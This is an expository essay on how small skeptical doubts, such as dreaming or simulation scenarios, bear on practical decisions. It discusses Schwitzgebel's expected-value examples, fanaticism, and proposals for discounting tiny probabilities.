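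He gives each outcome a value, counting an ordinary waking walk to the library as zero. Flying in a dream is worth 100, and a failed leap while awake costs 0.1. In a dream, walking on costs 1, because the trip is pointless, and a failed leap costs 1.05. He doesn't always manage to fly in his dreams, so he gives himself an even chance. The expected value of each option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability:

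- Leap: 0.003 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.003 × 0.5 × (−1.05) + 0.997 × (−0.1) ≈ +0.05
- Walk on: 0.003 × (−1) + 0.997 × 0 = −0.003

Leaping is the better choice even though Eric Schwitzgebel was over 99% sure that it would fail. In *The Weirdness of the World*, he compares it to scratching a free lottery ticket.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. With his other figures unchanged, leaping is better only if the chance of dreaming is above about 0.2%, so at his usual 0.1% he should have kept walking. If people had been watching, and a failed leap had a value of -1 instead of -0.1, the chance of dreaming would have had to be above about 2%. He agrees that the occasion was unusual and that he could not keep leaping, since each failure should make him less confident that he is dreaming or that he can fly.

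The second decision came on a spring day in his garden. He had tea and a favourite book by Jorge Luis Borges in front of him, and then he noticed the weeds. Reading was worth 2 at the time and 1 later, while weeding was worth −1 at the time and 4 later, so both came to 3. He then allowed a 1% chance that he was in some skeptical scenario, with only an even chance that the later benefits would arrive. This takes half a percent off those benefits:

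- Borges: 2 + 0.995 × 1 = 2.995
- Weeding: −1 + 0.995 × 4 = 2.980

He read the book instead of weeding. If the later benefits of weeding had been worth 4.02 rather than 4, he should have weeded despite his doubt.

The table shows how the two decisions change with the size of the doubt. A minus sign means that walking on is better.

| Doubt | Advantage of leaping over walking | Advantage of Borges over weeding |
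|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.41 | 0.015 |
| 0.3% | +0.05 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1% | −0.05 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001% | −0.0995 | 0.000015 |
| None | −0.1 | 0 |

Any doubt can break an exact tie, but if it gives one option an advantage of only 0.000015, a passing cloud would matter more to someone reading outdoors. The difference between 99% and 99.999% confidence therefore changes a choice only when the options are almost equal, or when an attempt requires little compared with what it might gain. Schwitzgebel does not think his doubts give him reason to spend his retirement savings on a wild night in Las Vegas.

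Even a fairly large doubt doesn't change what people do if they can't act on it. On a rough descent into New York, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. He also put his chance of being in a short-lived simulation at about one in 1,000, and thought many such simulations would end soon. By these estimates, he was at least ten times as likely to die that day from a simulation ending as from a plane crash. But he could only sit still in either case, and the thought neither alarmed him nor comforted him much.

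He is less comfortable with what his doubts imply about how to weigh other people's interests. If he is only 99.8% sure that someone exists, he has a reason to count their pleasure slightly less than his own. He replies that selfish choices often aim at long-term goals, such as money or a career, and that doubts about the future weaken the case for those choices too.

### Staking a retirement fund on being awake

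In a 2014 draft of *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel writes that he would bet a lot of money that he is awake, but not his entire retirement fund to win a dollar. He says this while arguing that 99.999% confidence would be too high. If the fund holds $500,000 and every dollar matters equally, anyone whose doubt is below about 1 in 500,000 should take the bet, so refusing it seems to show a larger doubt.

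Nearly everyone would refuse, but at least three reasons for refusing have little to do with the chance of being asleep. One is the fear of ruin. If losing the fund is ten times as bad as its dollar value suggests, only someone with a doubt below 1 in 5 million should accept, so someone who is 99.9999% sure of being awake (a doubt of 1 in a million) should refuse. People are cautious even when they know the odds. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum essay, discusses the premium that people want before they accept a bet they know gives them an even chance of winning or losing $100.

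A stranger who wants to bet that we are asleep may also have a trick in mind, such as an odd definition of "awake". Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the fund to a trick would cost us $50 on average, far more than the dollar we hope to win.

The third reason is that I may not really pay if I lose. If I am awake, I win a dollar, and if I am asleep, I hand over an imaginary fund and wake up with my savings intact. Going by the payoffs alone, I should accept the bet no matter how likely it is that I am dreaming, so neither accepting nor refusing shows how confident I am that I am awake.

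The final version of *1% Skepticism* leaves out the retirement fund. Schwitzgebel instead considers a bet that he does not often have experiences like his present ones while asleep, and he isn't sure he would risk $1,000 to win $250 on it. Yet his credence in this claim is about 96%, so the bet would gain him 0.96 × $250 − 0.04 × $1,000, or $200, on average. Anyone who inferred his credence from this understandable hesitation would get a figure much too low.

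### Why 99.9% is not another way to write "certain"

People who learn that they can never be 100% certain often start saying "99%" or "99.9%" instead. This does little harm in conversation, but it can be a serious mistake when judging risks people take every day.

| Chance of dying each day | Chance of surviving three years | Time until survival is an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 60,000 | 69 days |
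| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 1.9 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.9% | 190 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,900 years |

Someone who is "99.9% sure" of surviving each day has only about a one-third chance of surviving three years. People could also make the opposite mistake and never go out because they wrongly believed that they had a 0.1% chance of dying whenever they left the house.

The table applies to risks that arise afresh each day. A demon who has been deceiving me since birth is different, because he is either there the whole time or not at all. If I give him a probability of 0.1% today, I should still give him about 0.1% in three years.

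In the forum debates on extreme confidence, one writer sorts improbable claims into three grades:

- Some have a probability of about 1%. We should avoid betting our lives on these if we can.
- Some have a probability of about one in a million. Many common ways to die belong here, including a crash on a 100-mile car trip.
- Some are so improbable that they would matter only if our evidence were radically different. The writer's example is demons overrunning the Earth.

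Schwitzgebel gives all skeptical scenarios together a credence of 0.1% to 1%, which is in or near the first grade. His credence that aliens put his brain in a vat last night is below one in a million, so it belongs in the second grade at most. Extreme credence begins between those two grades, at a doubt of one in 100,000.

A one in a million risk of death can justify an easy precaution, such as fastening a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but denies that it justifies every sacrifice, however large, for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. We don't even know of an easy precaution against Descartes's demon.

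### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

If we always choose the option with the highest expected value, even a tiny probability can decide what we do. Schwitzgebel imagines having a credence of 1 in 10⁵⁰ that there is a being who would reward him for weeding with 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure. The expected gain from weeding is then one lifetime of pleasure, which is worth far more than an afternoon reading Borges, so by this rule he should weed.

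Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that for any certain good, there is some greater good that would be better to have at even the tiniest probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a story to show how easily we can arrive at it. Someone with a year to live meets the devil, who offers ten happy years with a probability of 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹.

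Schwitzgebel considers the objection that if he takes seriously the possibility that he is dreaming, he should also worry about a god who will damn him for trying to fly. In the 2014 draft, he replies that he has reasons to think he might be dreaming but none to believe in this god. Even if he gave the god a probability of one in 10³⁰, he should give about the same probability to a god who rewards people for trying to fly, and the two possibilities would cancel out.

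He defends this cancellation more fully in *The Weirdness of the World*. We have no settled opinion about how probable gods who love right feet are, but we are much surer that stepping off with the right foot is about as good in the long run as stepping off with the left. He thinks we can use this surer opinion to set our opinions about the gods, unless we discover a reason to favour one god over another.

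The main objection is that the probabilities have to match very closely for the two possibilities to cancel. Suppose the rewarding god has a probability of 1.01 in 10⁵⁰, the punishing god has a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, and each controls 10⁵⁰ lifetimes. The difference is still worth a hundredth of a lifetime, which is more than enough to settle whether to weed. If the reward is infinite, any difference in probability is enough. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that such possibilities always cancel exactly.

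Schwitzgebel's answer seems right for gods we have just made up, since we have no more reason to believe in one than in its opposite. It is weaker when there is even slight evidence on one side, such as a long tradition that promises rewards for a particular way of life. His two other reasons for disregarding remote possibilities don't depend on an exact balance. One is that 10²⁰ years of bliss may not be 10²⁰ times as good as one year. The other is that he cares more about avoiding losses than making gains, so he might reasonably refuse to give up chocolate for life in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

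### Ignoring what is improbable enough

A simpler policy is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and calls it "Nicolausian discounting", after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714.

We then have to decide how small a doubt must be before we can ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the French naturalist Buffon's 1777 answer. Buffon thought we may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 disregards the possibility that he will die within a day, although the odds against it are only 10,189 to 1. This threshold would let us ignore every doubt that extreme credence allows, but not Schwitzgebel's 0.1%. But the man may be wrong to disregard his risk, since he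 would have about a 10% chance of dying within three years if it stayed the same every day.

Nicholas Smith argues that for each decision, there is some probability below which we need not consider an outcome, though this threshold can differ between decisions. His reason is that no one can follow a rule with infinite precision. If a recipe requires 200 grams of flour, a cook who uses 200.01 grams has followed it. In decision theory, we already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and Smith thinks we also follow that rule if we ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. But his argument permits us to ignore them without requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could therefore still pay a fortune for a tiny chance of a huge prize without breaking Smith's rule.

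The main difficulty with thresholds is that many negligible possibilities can add up to one that matters. Pruss (2022), who wants to improve the policy rather than reject it, gives an example in *How to discount small probabilities*. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number, and you win that many dollars, or lose one dollar if it picks −1. If the highest number is 20,000, you win almost $10,000 on average. Yet each number has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so with Buffon's threshold you would ignore every possible result.

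We could group the results, for example by considering only the chance of winning at least $1,000, but we would then need a rule for grouping. Skeptical scenarios raise the same problem because each detailed story has a negligible probability, but Schwitzgebel's total for all of them is not negligible. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads back to verdicts much like the fanatic's or makes our preferences circular, so that we prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He thinks letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

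Even if someone finds a good rule, it will not show that the possibilities we ignore have a probability of zero. Monton's proposal is about making decisions, not about what to believe. A commenter on the forum post *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop out* says he calls the chance that there is no chair under him "epsilon" because working out a figure would take more effort than it was worth, not because he thinks the chance is zero.

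The difference between a small doubt and none matters when new evidence arrives. Someone eating breakfast may reasonably ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance that the house is on fire. If they then smell smoke, and the smell is 10,000 times as likely if there is a fire than if there isn't, the probability rises to about 9% and they should get up and look. If their credence had been exactly zero, the smell would not have raised it, and they would have had no reason to check.

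The same is true of the demon. Someone who gives him a probability of one in 10,000 and someone who gives him one in a trillion may both have what Descartes called moral certainty that he does not exist. But after seeing evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if he exists as if he doesn't, the first should think there is about an even chance that he is real, while the second should still put the probability at about one in 100 million.
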